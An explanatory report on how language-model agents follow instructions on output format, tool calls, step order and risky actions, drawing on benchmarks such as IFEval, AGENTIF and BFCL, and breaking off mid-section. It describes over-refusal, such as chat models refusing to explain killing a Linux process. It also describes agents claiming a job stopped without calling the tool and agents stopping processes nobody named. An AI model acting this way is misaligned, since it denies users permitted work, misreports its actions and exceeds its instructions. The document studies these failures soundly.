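# How faithfully language-model agents follow instructions on format, tool calls and risky actions

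## What an agent is told, and how training shapes its response

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that produces text, chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. Agents search databases, edit files, run code, issue refunds and send messages. People direct them mostly in plain language. A developer writes standing instructions, and a user adds a request. Together, these specify the format of the answer, the functions the agent may use, the order of the steps, and the actions it may take without asking.

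Instruction fidelity is how often and how completely a model follows explicit instructions, measured separately from whether it can do the task. An agent can fix a bug correctly and still fail on fidelity because it added pleasantries to its answer that the next program could not parse. It can also report a wrong result in exactly the required format. One suspected cause of poor fidelity is the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, because it instils habits that can override instructions. Several other causes produce the same symptoms, so each failure has to be diagnosed separately.

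### One request through the agent loop

Suppose a developer sets up an agent to look after a test server. The standing instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, read:

> You maintain a test server. Stop any process the user names, without asking for confirmation. Save the process's log before you stop it. End with a JSON object that has two fields, `stopped` and `log_file`, and write nothing else.

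JSON is a plain-text notation for named fields and their values. The developer also supplies three tools, `find_process`, `save_log` and `stop_process`. Each has a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have. The schema for `stop_process` might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "stop_process",
  "description": "Stop a running process on the test server.",
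  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pid": {"type": "integer"},
      "mode": {"type": "string", "enum": ["gentle", "force"]}
    },
    "required": ["pid", "mode"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

A user then types that the nightly report job is stuck and asks the agent to kill it.

Before the model runs, the surrounding software joins all of this into one long string of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the code that does this, called the chat template. It labels each message with a role (system for the standing instructions, user for the person's requests, assistant for the model's own output) and puts special marker tokens between messages. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says that the company's software also adds tool definitions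 to the system message, in a syntax the model met in training. The model therefore reads the tool list as text, and long tool schemas use up the limited amount of text it can take in.

The model first outputs a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments. Here it calls `find_process` with "report" as the name to look for. Nothing happens on the server until the software parses the call and runs the function. The software then appends the result (process number 4127) to the string and runs the model again on the longer string. In the second round, the model calls `save_log` and gets back a file path. In the third, it calls `stop_process` with 4127 and "gentle". In the fourth, it makes no call and writes the JSON object, which the software passes on as the final report. Lambert writes this loop in eight lines of Python. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*,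 an account of the company's coding agent, describes the same cycle, in which rounds of tool calls continue until the model gives a final response.

### Four kinds of instruction

The developer's short text contains instructions of four kinds, and the agent can break any one of them while it keeps the rest.

The last sentence of the system prompt specifies the output format. If the agent stops the right job but writes "Certainly! I've stopped the process for you" above a correct JSON object, a program that requires an opening brace first will reject the whole report, even though a person would hardly mind. Lambert lists "Certainly!" among the stock phrases of early chat models whose training had optimized too heavily for a flawed measure of quality.

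Tool protocol is the set of rules for making calls, and here most of those rules are in the schemas. The agent breaks protocol if it passes the word "report" as a `pid` when the schema requires an integer, or if it calls a nonexistent `kill_process` function because the user wrote "kill". The software can catch both errors, but it can't catch the agent passing 4172 instead of 4127, because the wrong process ID is still a valid integer.

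An agent can also carry out every step but in the wrong order. If it is told to save the log and then stop the job, but stops the job first, every call is still valid and its final report looks the same as a faithful one. Anything the job held in memory and had not yet written to its log may be lost. Someone has to read the calls in sequence to find this failure.

Finally, the prompt determines whether the agent should act. The agent may refuse to kill any job, or ask for confirmation when the developer had ruled that out. Either response is called over-refusal if the rules in force permit the action. The agent can also do too much, such as stopping a second job that looked stuck but that nobody had named. These failures are the hardest to score because the scorer must first decide what the rules permitted, and people disagree about that far more than about whether a brace is missing.

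### What each stage of post-training rewards

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of text. Lambert gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base fills in George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answers in two sentences and stops. Both models had learned the fact, but they respond differently because of post-training, which is all the training after a model has learned to predict text. Post-training usually produces an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests, mostly in conversation.

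Post-training traditionally starts with example answers. Trainers collect prompts with good responses and continue the earlier next-token training, scoring the model only on how well it predicts each token of the response. The examples at this stage include no bad answers. For agents, the examples include tool calls, but trainers leave the tool results out of the scoring because the model will not have to write them. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe others copied, was trained on about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them machine-written. According to Lambert, this stage teaches formatting and the basics of choosing a tool.

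The next stage of training uses comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an early interface from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the labeller chatted with a model and marked a preference between two replies on an eight-point scale. The trainers then reduced each rating to a choice of one reply over the other. The chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, so even when both break an instruction, training treats one of them as the answer to imitate.

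Paying people to judge every answer a model produces in training would cost too much, so trainers fit a reward model to the comparisons. They usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the chosen answers score above the rejected ones. The reward model learns to score answers by whatever features predict people's choices. These include quality, but also length, formatting and agreement with the user, which Lambert names as known biases in such data.

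In the reinforcement learning step that follows, the model being trained answers a new set of prompts, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the text coherent. Because the score covers the whole answer, ignoring a forty-word limit lowers the score of an answer that reads well only to the extent that the reward model has learned to penalize it.

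A newer stage replaces the learned score with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the output, with no judgement of preference. Mathematics and code came first, but tool calls suit the method well. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) uses the reward

$$\max(0,\; 0.2f + 0.3n + 0.5a - 0.1s)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the output parses as a list of calls, $n$ is the fraction of function names that match the reference answer, $a$ is the fraction for arguments, and $s$ is the number of surplus calls. Output that does not parse earns zero overall. If the server agent calls `stop_process` with the right number but "force" where the reference has "gentle", it gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25, or 0.75. When the right move is to call nothing, calling nothing earns 1 and any call earns 0. Tone has no place in this formula, and a courteous refusal in prose earns nothing where a call was due.

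Developers no longer run these stages just once and in order. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from China, was trained on a first set of examples, then with large-scale reinforcement learning, then on some 800,000 further examples, and finally in a round that mixed verifiable rewards with reward models. Several developers in 2026 train separate specialist models and then train one final model to learn from all of them; Kimi K3 learned from nine. As a result, outsiders can seldom tell which stage caused an odd habit in a finished model.

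### Why people mostly compare conversational answers

Training on human comparisons does not require conversation. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare clips of agents playing Atari games, in work that Lambert treats as the main ancestor of the field. Comparing chat replies became common later, when laboratories applied the technique to summaries, questions and dialogue. In that setting, a complete episode is one prompt and one answer. The answer does not change what comes next, and a labeller can read two answers side by side in a minute.

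This is hard to apply to an agent's work. Two runs on the same request diverge after the first call, each may go on for dozens of steps, and the labeller would have to inspect the state of a server to know which went better. According to Lambert, paying people to write such runs by hand is expensive, so most training data for tool use is synthetic. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) finds that existing reward-model benchmarks also typically judge single responses, and proposes one that compares whole runs, including cases where the agent should refuse, where no tool is relevant, and where it must recover from an error.

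*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that reward models trained to score prose do not carry over to tool calls. It assembled 1,500 requests, each paired with a correct tool call and an incorrect one that a model had actually produced. In 650 of the pairs the error was a wrong parameter value, such as a player count of 5 where the user wanted 6; only 15 had a bad output format. It then tested whether eight reward models that do well on a standard benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety would score the correct call higher. Most did poorly, though results varied considerably between models, while large language models that compared the two calls directly all got above 80 percent right. The reward models' poor results are about what one would expect of scorers that learned from prose, since two calls that differ in one digit have the same style. The experiment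 did not test agents trained with these reward models, so it leaves open how much damage a poor scorer does.

Trainers also have ways around the problem. Lambert describes an automatic way to build comparisons for constraints, in which trainers generate one answer with the constraint in the prompt and one without it, then label the first as the winner. Comparing whole runs can improve an agent's decisions about when to call a tool, and for longer tasks reinforcement learning can reward success in the environment. But that reward can miss errors. For example, a checker that tests only whether process 4127 has stopped will give full reward to an agent that saved the log too late.

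### Trained preference and its rivals

A trained preference is a tendency toward certain answers or actions that comes from post-training and persists even when the prompt asks for something else. Evidence that a tendency comes from post-training does not establish that it persists against the prompt, or vice versa.

The best-known example, which resembles the server example, dates from 2023, when chat models refused to tell users how to kill a Linux process, a routine task for programmers. Lambert reproduces one reply in which the model declines to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being", and a similar apology from Claude 2.1. These refusals may partly reflect a learned reaction to the word "kill", but Lambert points out that the system prompt and other deployment settings also shaped them. He adds that such refusals have become rarer as developers changed their training data.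 OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can teach models behaviour the company did not intend, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug.

To show that a failure comes from a trained preference, a researcher has to exclude at least five other explanations.

The simplest explanation for a model's failure to follow an instruction is lack of ability. A model that cannot count words will miss a word limit regardless of how it tends to respond to instructions. Testing the skill on its own helps identify this cause, and so does comparing the model before and after post-training. But the comparison doesn't cleanly separate ability from tendency, because base models follow instructions unreliably and heavy post-training changes both.

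An ambiguous instruction can make a sensible response look like disobedience. If two processes on the server have "report" in their names, the agent may be right to ask the user which one they mean, even if the prompt forbids asking for confirmation. OpenAI's guide suggests an "intern test" for tool descriptions, which checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the text the model gets. The guide also advises developers to design schemas that rule out invalid calls. Its example of a bad design is a light switch with separate `on` and `off` settings, since a caller can set both to true.

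When instructions conflict, it is harder to tell whether an agent is following one of them or acting on a trained preference. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) ranks the authority of the instructions its models receive, and has the model obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. Some of its rules are fixed, others are defaults that an explicit instruction can override, and its guidance on agents favours reversible actions. An agent that hesitates to carry out an order may therefore be following a higher-ranked rule, although it also learned to respect that ranking in training. If the agent still hesitates after an instruction with the authority to override the rule, that looks like a trained preference. When the rule is fixed, hesitating looks like obedience.

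The decoder, the software that selects each next token from the model's probabilities, can make an agent's output more or less faithful to its instructions. Under constrained decoding, it blocks every token that would break a grammar or schema. OpenAI's "strict" mode guarantees that a call's arguments will follow the developer's schema, but only if the schema stays within a supported subset. Even a perfect record of valid arguments in that mode doesn't show what the model would have written without the constraint. A schema with no field for objections can also hide that the model was about to raise one.

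The software around the model also affects how an agent responds. A product may run separate safety filters that intercept a request before the model receives it, so the user sees only a refusal. Software may also shorten long tool results to save room, or lose part of the history between rounds. OpenAI warns developers who use its reasoning models that they must send the model's earlier reasoning items back with each tool result. If the server agent skips `save_log`, the first thing to check is whether the sentence requiring it was still in the string the model received.

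## How reliably models obey format and content constraints

Format instructions are the easiest kind to score, because a short program can often decide whether the output obeys them. For the server agent's final report, the program could be this:

```python
import json

def obeys(report):
    try:
        data = json.loads(report)
    except ValueError:
        return False
    return isinstance(data, dict) and set(data) == {"stopped", "log_file"}
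```

The function parses the whole report as JSON and compares the field names with the two that the developer required. A stray "Certainly!" or an extra field makes it return `False`. Other constraints need even less code. The program checks a word limit by splitting the text at the spaces and counting the pieces, and it checks a ban on commas by searching for one. The result is always yes or no, and the same output always gets the same result.

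Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They chose 25 types of checkable constraint, such as a minimum length, a keyword that must appear a set number of times, an answer all in lowercase, or a fixed closing phrase. They created 541 prompts by attaching one to three of these constraints to ordinary writing requests, using a language model to remove contradictory combinations and reword the rest, and then editing the results by hand.

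Some cases are hard to judge even with a program. Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type will make a plain text search fail, and IFEval's strict score counts this as a failure. For the loose score, the program also checks the answer with the asterisks, first line or last line removed, and with every combination of these changes. It accepts the answer if any version passes. It tries removing the first line because chat models often open with "Sure, here it is:".

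A model can therefore pass on the loose score despite the habit that would break the server agent's report. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed every constraint in 76.9 percent of prompts on the strict score and 79.3 percent on the loose one. Chatty text around the answer and stray bold type therefore explained at most 2.4 percentage points of its failures, and it failed about a fifth of the prompts on both scores.

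### Each constraint, or all of them

IFEval also measures completeness with two scores, the share of individual constraints a model met and the share of prompts in which it met all of them. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports both for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after further training. The model met 647 of 834 constraints (77.6 percent) and met every constraint in 380 of 541 prompts (70.2 percent). The scores are close because IFEval prompts have about 1.5 constraints on average.

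With more constraints the two scores move apart quickly. If a model meets each of $k$ constraints with probability $p$, and the failures are independent of each other, then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ met}) = p^k.$$

If a model meets each of ten constraints 95 percent of the time, and failures are independent, it meets all ten in about 60 percent of its responses ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The other four in ten violate at least one constraint. To meet all ten in 95 percent of responses, the model would have to meet each constraint about 99.5 percent of the time. A program that reads the output usually needs every constraint met, so the all-constraint score matters more to a developer than the per-constraint score.

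The calculation above assumes that failures are independent and that $p$ stays at 95 percent. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on sets of one to twelve constraints, drawn from 36 checkable types. Pairs of constraints showed little tendency to fail together, with an average correlation of 0.067. But $p$ fell as constraints were added. The models met a lone constraint about 72 percent of the time, and each extra constraint cut the average to about 92 percent of its previous level. The calculation is therefore on the optimistic side.

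The formula also fits single models better than averages over many models. With eight constraints, Vasileva's 15 models met 40.7 percent of constraints on average and fully satisfied 5.7 percent of prompts, but the formula gives $0.407^8$, or less than 0.1 percent. A few strong models probably produced most of the complete successes.

Many of the failures were near misses. Vasileva also computed a score with partial credit, in which writing 48 words when the prompt asked for 50 earns 0.96. Llama 3.1 405B scored 74.6 percent on that measure but fully met only 46.4 percent of constraints. A model that writes 48 words has evidently considered the instruction, so its failure looks more like poor counting than a habit that overrides the request. Asking the models to plan first did not help. With a chance to correct their answers, or with five tries, they could handle only one or two more constraints.

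### Small changes to a prompt

A model can pass one prompt and fail a near copy of it. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the required word count in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. When the limit went from "at most 600" to "at most 610", the small model Qwen3-8B began to fail many prompts, even though the new limit is easier to meet.

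They then built a larger test, IFEval++, which adds nine variants to each of the 541 prompts. One prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about getting a good night's sleep. Three of its variants reword the request without changing the task. Three add a compatible requirement that the checker doesn't test, such as a blank line between paragraphs. Three change the constraint itself, for example to around 450 words. If a prompt's constraint has nothing to adjust, these last three change the task instead. A language model wrote the variants, and another model call, which was given the checking code, screened them. In a trial on 3,000 deliberately broken prompts, the screen caught all but three.

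Dong and colleagues tested 46 models using reliable@10, which counts a success only if the model passes the original prompt and all nine variants. OpenAI's GPT-5 held up best, falling from 95.9 percent on the original prompts to 78.4 percent on the groups of ten. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best open model, fell from 92.1 to 71.0 percent, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.0 to 22.2 percent.

Some drop is expected, because any model that sometimes fails will score lower when it has to pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt independently 95.9 percent of the time, it would have passed all ten in 66 percent of groups. It did better than that, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups.

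When Llama-3.3-70B answered the same prompt ten times with random sampling, it passed all ten in 85.6 percent of cases, so the variants lowered its score more than randomness did. Rewording alone had little effect. The model passed an original and all three of its rewordings 88.9 percent of the time, but passed an original and all three versions with an added requirement only 80.0 percent of the time. Most of the drop therefore came from small changes in what the prompt asked for.

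The size of the drop also depends heavily on the constraint. The table gives percentages for six strong models, including GPT-5.

| Constraint | Prompts passed, average of six | All ten passed, average of six | All ten passed, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title in double angle brackets | 99.1 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| No commas | 97.9 | 86.6 | 92.9 |
| Forbidden words | 94.3 | 69.8 | 75.0 |
| Number of words | 89.7 | 63.3 | 88.0 |
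| Whole answer in JSON | 92.5 | 56.8 | 52.9 |
| Whole answer in capitals | 79.7 | 38.7 | 44.0 |

The JSON row matters most for agents, and GPT-5 scores below the average there, but the sample is small. The ten-prompt scores for JSON are all multiples of one seventeenth, so they probably come from 17 groups, and one group would change a model's score by about six points.

Dong and colleagues suggest that models have trouble with capitals because they can't easily tell which tokens contain lowercase letters, and with word counts because tokens don't line up with words. Such limits on ability can't be the whole explanation, because a small model could often produce a compliant answer if it had several tries. With three samples per prompt and a program to pick out a passing one, Qwen3-4B beat Llama-3.3-70B's single attempts. More reasoning before the answer usually helped too, but a system prompt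 telling the models to follow instructions carefully did not.

### System prompts from real agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that are closer to what an agent reads than IFEval's short writing requests are. It collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from public code repositories and 10 from industrial use. GPT-4o drafted user requests to go with them, and people rewrote the requests to make them realistic. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

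The constraints cover format, meaning (such as tone or required content) and tool use. Some are direct instructions, some apply only under a condition, and some are given only through an example to imitate. A program checks what it can, and GPT-4o judges the rest. Some checks use both. For example, to check the length of an abstract, GPT-4o finds the abstract and a program counts its words.

The best score for individual constraints was 59.8 percent, from OpenAI's o1-mini. The best score for complete instructions was 27.2 percent, from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. GPT-4o met 58.5 percent of constraints on this benchmark, compared with a score of 87.0 on IFEval.

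These numbers don't fit the independence formula, which predicts that twelve constraints, each met 59.8 percent of the time, would all be met about 0.2 percent of the time. One likely reason is that the instructions vary widely in difficulty, so the complete successes come mostly from short ones with few constraints. The scorer also leaves out conditional constraints whose condition did not arise. On instructions longer than 6,000 words, every model's rate of complete success was close to zero.

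Models failed conditional constraints most often. Across the 15 models, success rates ranged from 24 to 42 percent on conditional constraints and from 40 to 46 percent on tool constraints. Models did much better at copying an example, with the best at 87 percent. To find out why models failed conditional constraints, Qi and colleagues took the failed cases from four models and removed the condition, so that the rule always applied. The model then obeyed in somewhat more than 30 percent of cases, which suggests that it had misjudged whether the condition held. In the other cases, it still broke the rule.

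In a sample of tool violations from the same four models, most involved using a forbidden tool or skipping a required one. Wrong tool names and wrong arguments were less common. Reasoning models skipped required tools more often than other models did. Qi and colleagues guess that they relied on what they had already learned. If so, the skipping would reflect a tendency of the model rather than a lack of skill.

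About a quarter of the instructions also contained rules about other rules, such as which of two constraints takes priority. Models did worst when such a rule required them to follow only one specific constraint. Some of these failures may come from conflicts in the prompt, so they are weak evidence that models disobey instructions.

### Scores in 2026

The strongest models have little room left to improve on IFEval. In *Eureka* (2024), the strongest models fully satisfied 80 to 82 percent of its prompts; GPT-5 reached 95.9 percent the following year. Some of the remaining failures come from errors in the test. Dong and colleagues found one prompt that required the model to repeat a sentence containing commas and also to use no commas. Another required the letter "o" at least six times, but the checker accepted only fewer than six. They fixed such items before running their own tests, but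 older scores include them.

Scores from different teams may not be comparable either. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that one common evaluation setup checks a model's reasoning text as well as its answer, so a comma in the reasoning can violate a ban on commas. The paper's two trained models scored 77.6 and 78.2 on final answers alone, and these scores can't be compared with those from the other setup.

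Developers have started to report results on harder tests. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on a small model, measures instruction following with IFBench, which uses constraint types that IFEval lacks. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads one to three IFBench constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns and scores only the last answer. It includes only conversations where a strong model met all the requirements in at least one of eight tries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models tested, passing 48.4 percent of tasks, and the average was 25.1 percent.

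Longer conversations were no harder, and the models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, so forgetting does not seem to be the cause. Most models passed only about a third as often with three constraints as with one. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's pass rate from 22.3 to 37.6 percent.

Newer models also do better on Vasileva's test, but even the best is far from a perfect score. GPT-5.5 led, meeting 79.8 percent of constraints and fully satisfying 64.2 percent of prompts across all set sizes. Its success rate fell below half at seven constraints, while 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

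AGENTIF's original results cover models up to the spring of 2025, so they are a poor guide to current agents. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *SEIF* (2026) lists it among six instruction-following benchmarks. A separate test with a similar name, *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), scores whole everyday tasks on a scale from 0 to 1. Its best agent, Manus, scored 0.645, and *OneDayAgent* (2026) later reported 0.821 with GLM-5.2. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so they can't be compared with AGENTIF's share of complete successes.

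Tests of complete agent tasks provide the closest thing to an all-constraint score for the newest models. *BizAgentBench* (2026) counts a business task as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and leaves protected things alone. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0 percent of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3 percent. When the same task had to succeed three times, GPT-6 Sol's success rate fell to 40.0 percent.

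In 15.6 percent of the failures in *Claw-Eval* (2026), another test of agents, the agent solved a different task or ignored a constraint or the output format. Most failures had other causes, such as unread data or a wrong argument value.

### What a passing score leaves out

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither IFEval nor their extension checks whether the answer does the task, so a model can keep a perfect score while its content gets worse. For example, 400 words of padding would pass a word-count check just as 400 words of advice about sleep would. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, addresses part of this problem by giving zero to any answer that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, though a fluent answer with little content would still pass.

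A judging model can look at content, but it may also miss the loss, because judges often work from a list of yes-or-no questions, and the disappearance of a useful paragraph will go undetected if no question covers it. When Xu and colleagues changed the judge for ComplexIF's second set of tasks, which covers tone, audience and similar matters, a model's score moved by 5 to 9 points, although the ranking of models hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on those tasks, but it had also written the user turns, supplied the answers that showed the tasks were solvable, and served as one of the three judges, so its lead is somewhat suspect.

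The usual tests also pair constraints with fairly easy requests. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) added IFEval constraints to other tasks, including maths problems, trivia questions and news summaries. When the constraint was written as ordinary text in the prompt, three models followed it less often as the accompanying task got harder. When the prompt made the constraint stand out, they followed it 90 to 100 percent of the time. The models could therefore meet the constraint while doing the task, so lack of ability explains the failures poorly. A trained preference does not explain them very well either, because a fixed habit should not change with the prompt's layout.

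A model can also score well without following instructions if the constraints match what it does by default. For example, a model that always answers in bullet points will pass every prompt that asks for them. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of coding agents, therefore scores only rules that go against the model's default behaviour. Where possible, the researchers identified that default by running the agent without any rules, and they labelled the remaining rules by judgement. IFEval doesn't make this distinction, so its scores mix constraints that a model would have met anyway with ones that required it to change its behaviour.

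## How a tool call is made and where it goes wrong

A tool call has to meet a format as strict as any in the previous section. A program rejects the server agent's final report if it contains a format error, but with an error in a call to `stop_process`, either nothing stops or the wrong process does. The model and the software around it share the work of making each call, so a call can fail even when the model has written it correctly.

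### From schema to running function

The chat template puts the tool schemas and the conversation into the prompt, then adds a marker that opens the model's turn. The model's first tokens determine whether it answers in prose or calls a tool. To call a tool, it writes the tool's name and then the arguments.

Each family of models learns its own syntax for tool calls in training. OpenAI's models write JSON, Google's Gemma 4 puts `call:get_weather` between special markers, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 uses XML-like tags (Wilson, 2026, *Your model isn’t bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, a guide from the voice-agent company LiveKit). The serving software, which runs the model and answers requests over a network, therefore needs a parser for that model's syntax. The parser finds the call in the model's text and copies it into a structured field. The agent's own software reads that field,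 can check the arguments against the schema, and runs the function.

| Step | Failure | Example on the test server | Can software catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to call | No call | The agent reports that the job has stopped but never called `stop_process` | Only by comparing the report with the record of calls |
| Decide whether to call | Needless call | The user asks what a process number is, and the agent searches the server | No, because the call is valid |
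| Pick a tool | Wrong tool | The agent calls `stop_process` when it should call `save_log` | Only if the tool doesn't exist |
| Fill in the arguments | Wrong value in valid syntax | The agent passes the wrong process number | Rarely |
| Write the call | Malformed output | The agent leaves out a closing brace | Yes |
| Read the call | Parser mismatch | The agent writes a correct call, and the server passes it on as ordinary text | Yes, if someone searches the text for tool names |

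A wrong value is the hardest of these to see in the call itself:

```json
{
  "name": "stop_process",
  "arguments": {"pid": 4172, "mode": "gentle"}
}
```

The call fits the schema, but it doesn't use the value that `find_process` returned, 4127. Among the wrong calls that Agarwal and colleagues collected for *ToolRM*, errors of this kind far outnumbered formatting errors.

Models still produce malformed output, though. Developers using Google's Gemini models complained in the forum thread *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI* that the models sometimes wrote Python code where the interface required JSON. These reports are anecdotal and don't establish how often the error occurs.

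A parser mismatch can look like a model failure. Wilson describes voice agents that read their tool calls aloud to customers because the server had no parser for the model's syntax and passed the calls on as speech. The model had picked a tool and filled in its arguments, so rewriting the prompt could not have helped.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores calls

The best-known test of tool calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) call it the de facto standard in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Each item gives the model a request and a set of function descriptions. BFCL parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which holds the function's name and the name and value of each argument, and checks it against a reference answer. Comparing the text directly would fail calls that differ from the reference only in spacing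 or in the order of named arguments. BFCL doesn't run the function for this check, and the same call always gets the same result.

The test has since grown. Version 1 covered single and parallel calls, version 2 added functions contributed by companies and open-source users, and version 3 added multi-turn tasks, according to *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the package page of Berkeley's Gorilla project. *RC-GRPO* (2026), which reports training agents on the multi-turn part, describes 200 hand-curated tasks, typically of 3 to 10 turns, in a simulated file system, a mock Twitter, a ticket system and a set of maths tools. Some multi-turn tests leave out a required parameter, and the model should ask for it rather than invent a value. The model passes the abstention tests by calling no function when none fits the request.

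Version 4 of the benchmark added web search, memory, and a test of how much a model's accuracy depends on the format of its calls. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two modes in which a model can take the benchmark. In prompt mode, the tool descriptions go into the prompt as plain text, and the benchmark parses the call from the model's answer. In native mode, the server formats the descriptions and parses the call, so the tester has to choose the right parser for each model. The testers could not find out what syntax to parse for Italy's Velvet models, which were reportedly trained in tool calling. The choice of notation affects prompt mode too. *Notation Matters* (2026) tested other ways of writing schemas and calls, but could not change the notation of calls in the multi-turn tests because the scorer for those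 tests accepts only Python syntax.

LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard, gives the weights for version 4. If $A$ is the score for web search and memory, $M$ for multi-turn tasks, $L$ and $N$ for the contributed and original single-turn items, and $I$ for abstention, then

$$\text{overall} = 0.4A + 0.3M + 0.1(L + N + I).$$

Format sensitivity does not count toward the total score, although it is the part that comes closest to measuring how faithfully a model follows instructions. A model could pick the right tool and arguments in one notation and fail when the prompt asks for another, without lowering its total score.

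These percentages come from a copy of Berkeley's leaderboard as updated on 12 April 2026, so the newest models are missing. The top score was 77.5%, and GLM-4.6 ranked fourth.

| Model and mode | Overall | Contributed single-turn | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6, thinking, native | 72.4 | 80.9 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 55.7 | 85.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning, native | 69.6 | 78.5 | 58.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 | 79.4 |
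| Kimi K2 Instruct, native | 59.1 | 78.7 | 50.6 | 66.5 | 29.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2, native | 55.9 | 70.4 | 28.1 | 75.5 | 45.8 | 79.4 |
| Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking, native | 51.4 | 79.4 | 51.1 | 21.5 | 36.8 | 83.1 |

Nanbeige, a three-billion-parameter model, surprisingly beats GPT-5.2 by 23 points on multi-turn tasks. Settings may explain part of the gap. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 69.6 with reasoning and 58.3 without it, and the GPT-5.2 entry doesn't list a reasoning setting. I would not read the multi-turn column as a ranking of general ability.

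LLM Reference also lists scores that model makers reported themselves. Sarvam reports 62.4 for its 105-billion-parameter model, Aleph Alpha 61.4 for Kolibri-1, and Nanbeige 56.5 for a newer three-billion-parameter model. InclusionAI reports 60.8 for LLaDA2.2-flash, but ran the test inside the coding agent Claude Code. Nobody at Berkeley checked these scores, and the test set-ups differ, so they don't belong in the same ranking.

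The syntax-tree check also depends on a list of accepted values for each argument. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, had a language model reword the requests in 200 single-turn BFCL items without changing their meaning. The scores of nine models fell by 7 to 17.5 percentage points. But 70 to 90 percent of the errors were mismatched argument values, and most of those were scoring mistakes. One item asked for the humidity in "Miami,Florida" and accepted "Miami", "Miami, Florida" or "FL". When the request was reworded to use "Miami,FL", models entered "Miami, FL" as the location and were marked wrong, though "FL", which names the whole state, would have been accepted.

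Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor's other test did find real errors. Developers with large collections of tools usually run a search first and show the model only the most relevant ones, so those tools tend to be similar. To imitate this, the researchers added about three related tools to each item, and scores fell by 1 to 7.5 points. When asked for Manchester United's Premier League ranking, one agent called a new tool that returned the whole league table instead of the one that looked up a single team. In most of the new failures, the model chose the wrong function or arguments, and six of the nine models made no syntax errors. All nine were among the leaders in January 2025, so the rates are probably out of date.

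### Instructions inside the schema

A schema can contain instructions as well as types, because each field can have a free-text description. Suppose the description of `stop_process` read "Ask the user to confirm before calling". The server agent's system prompt rules out asking, and both texts come from the developer, so the agent would have to disobey one of the developer's instructions whatever it did.

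*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) tested whether the location of instructions affects how models follow them. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories, according to whether the conclusion came before its reason, came after it, had no reason, or was only implied. The categories had made-up names such as "tomil" and "varek", so the models could learn the names' meanings only from the definitions. Lin put the same definitions in the system prompt, the user's message or the schema, and ran ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models five times each.

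When the definitions appeared in only one place, most models did about equally well whether that was the schema or the system prompt. The exceptions were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which did 11 to 13 points better when the definitions were in the system prompt.

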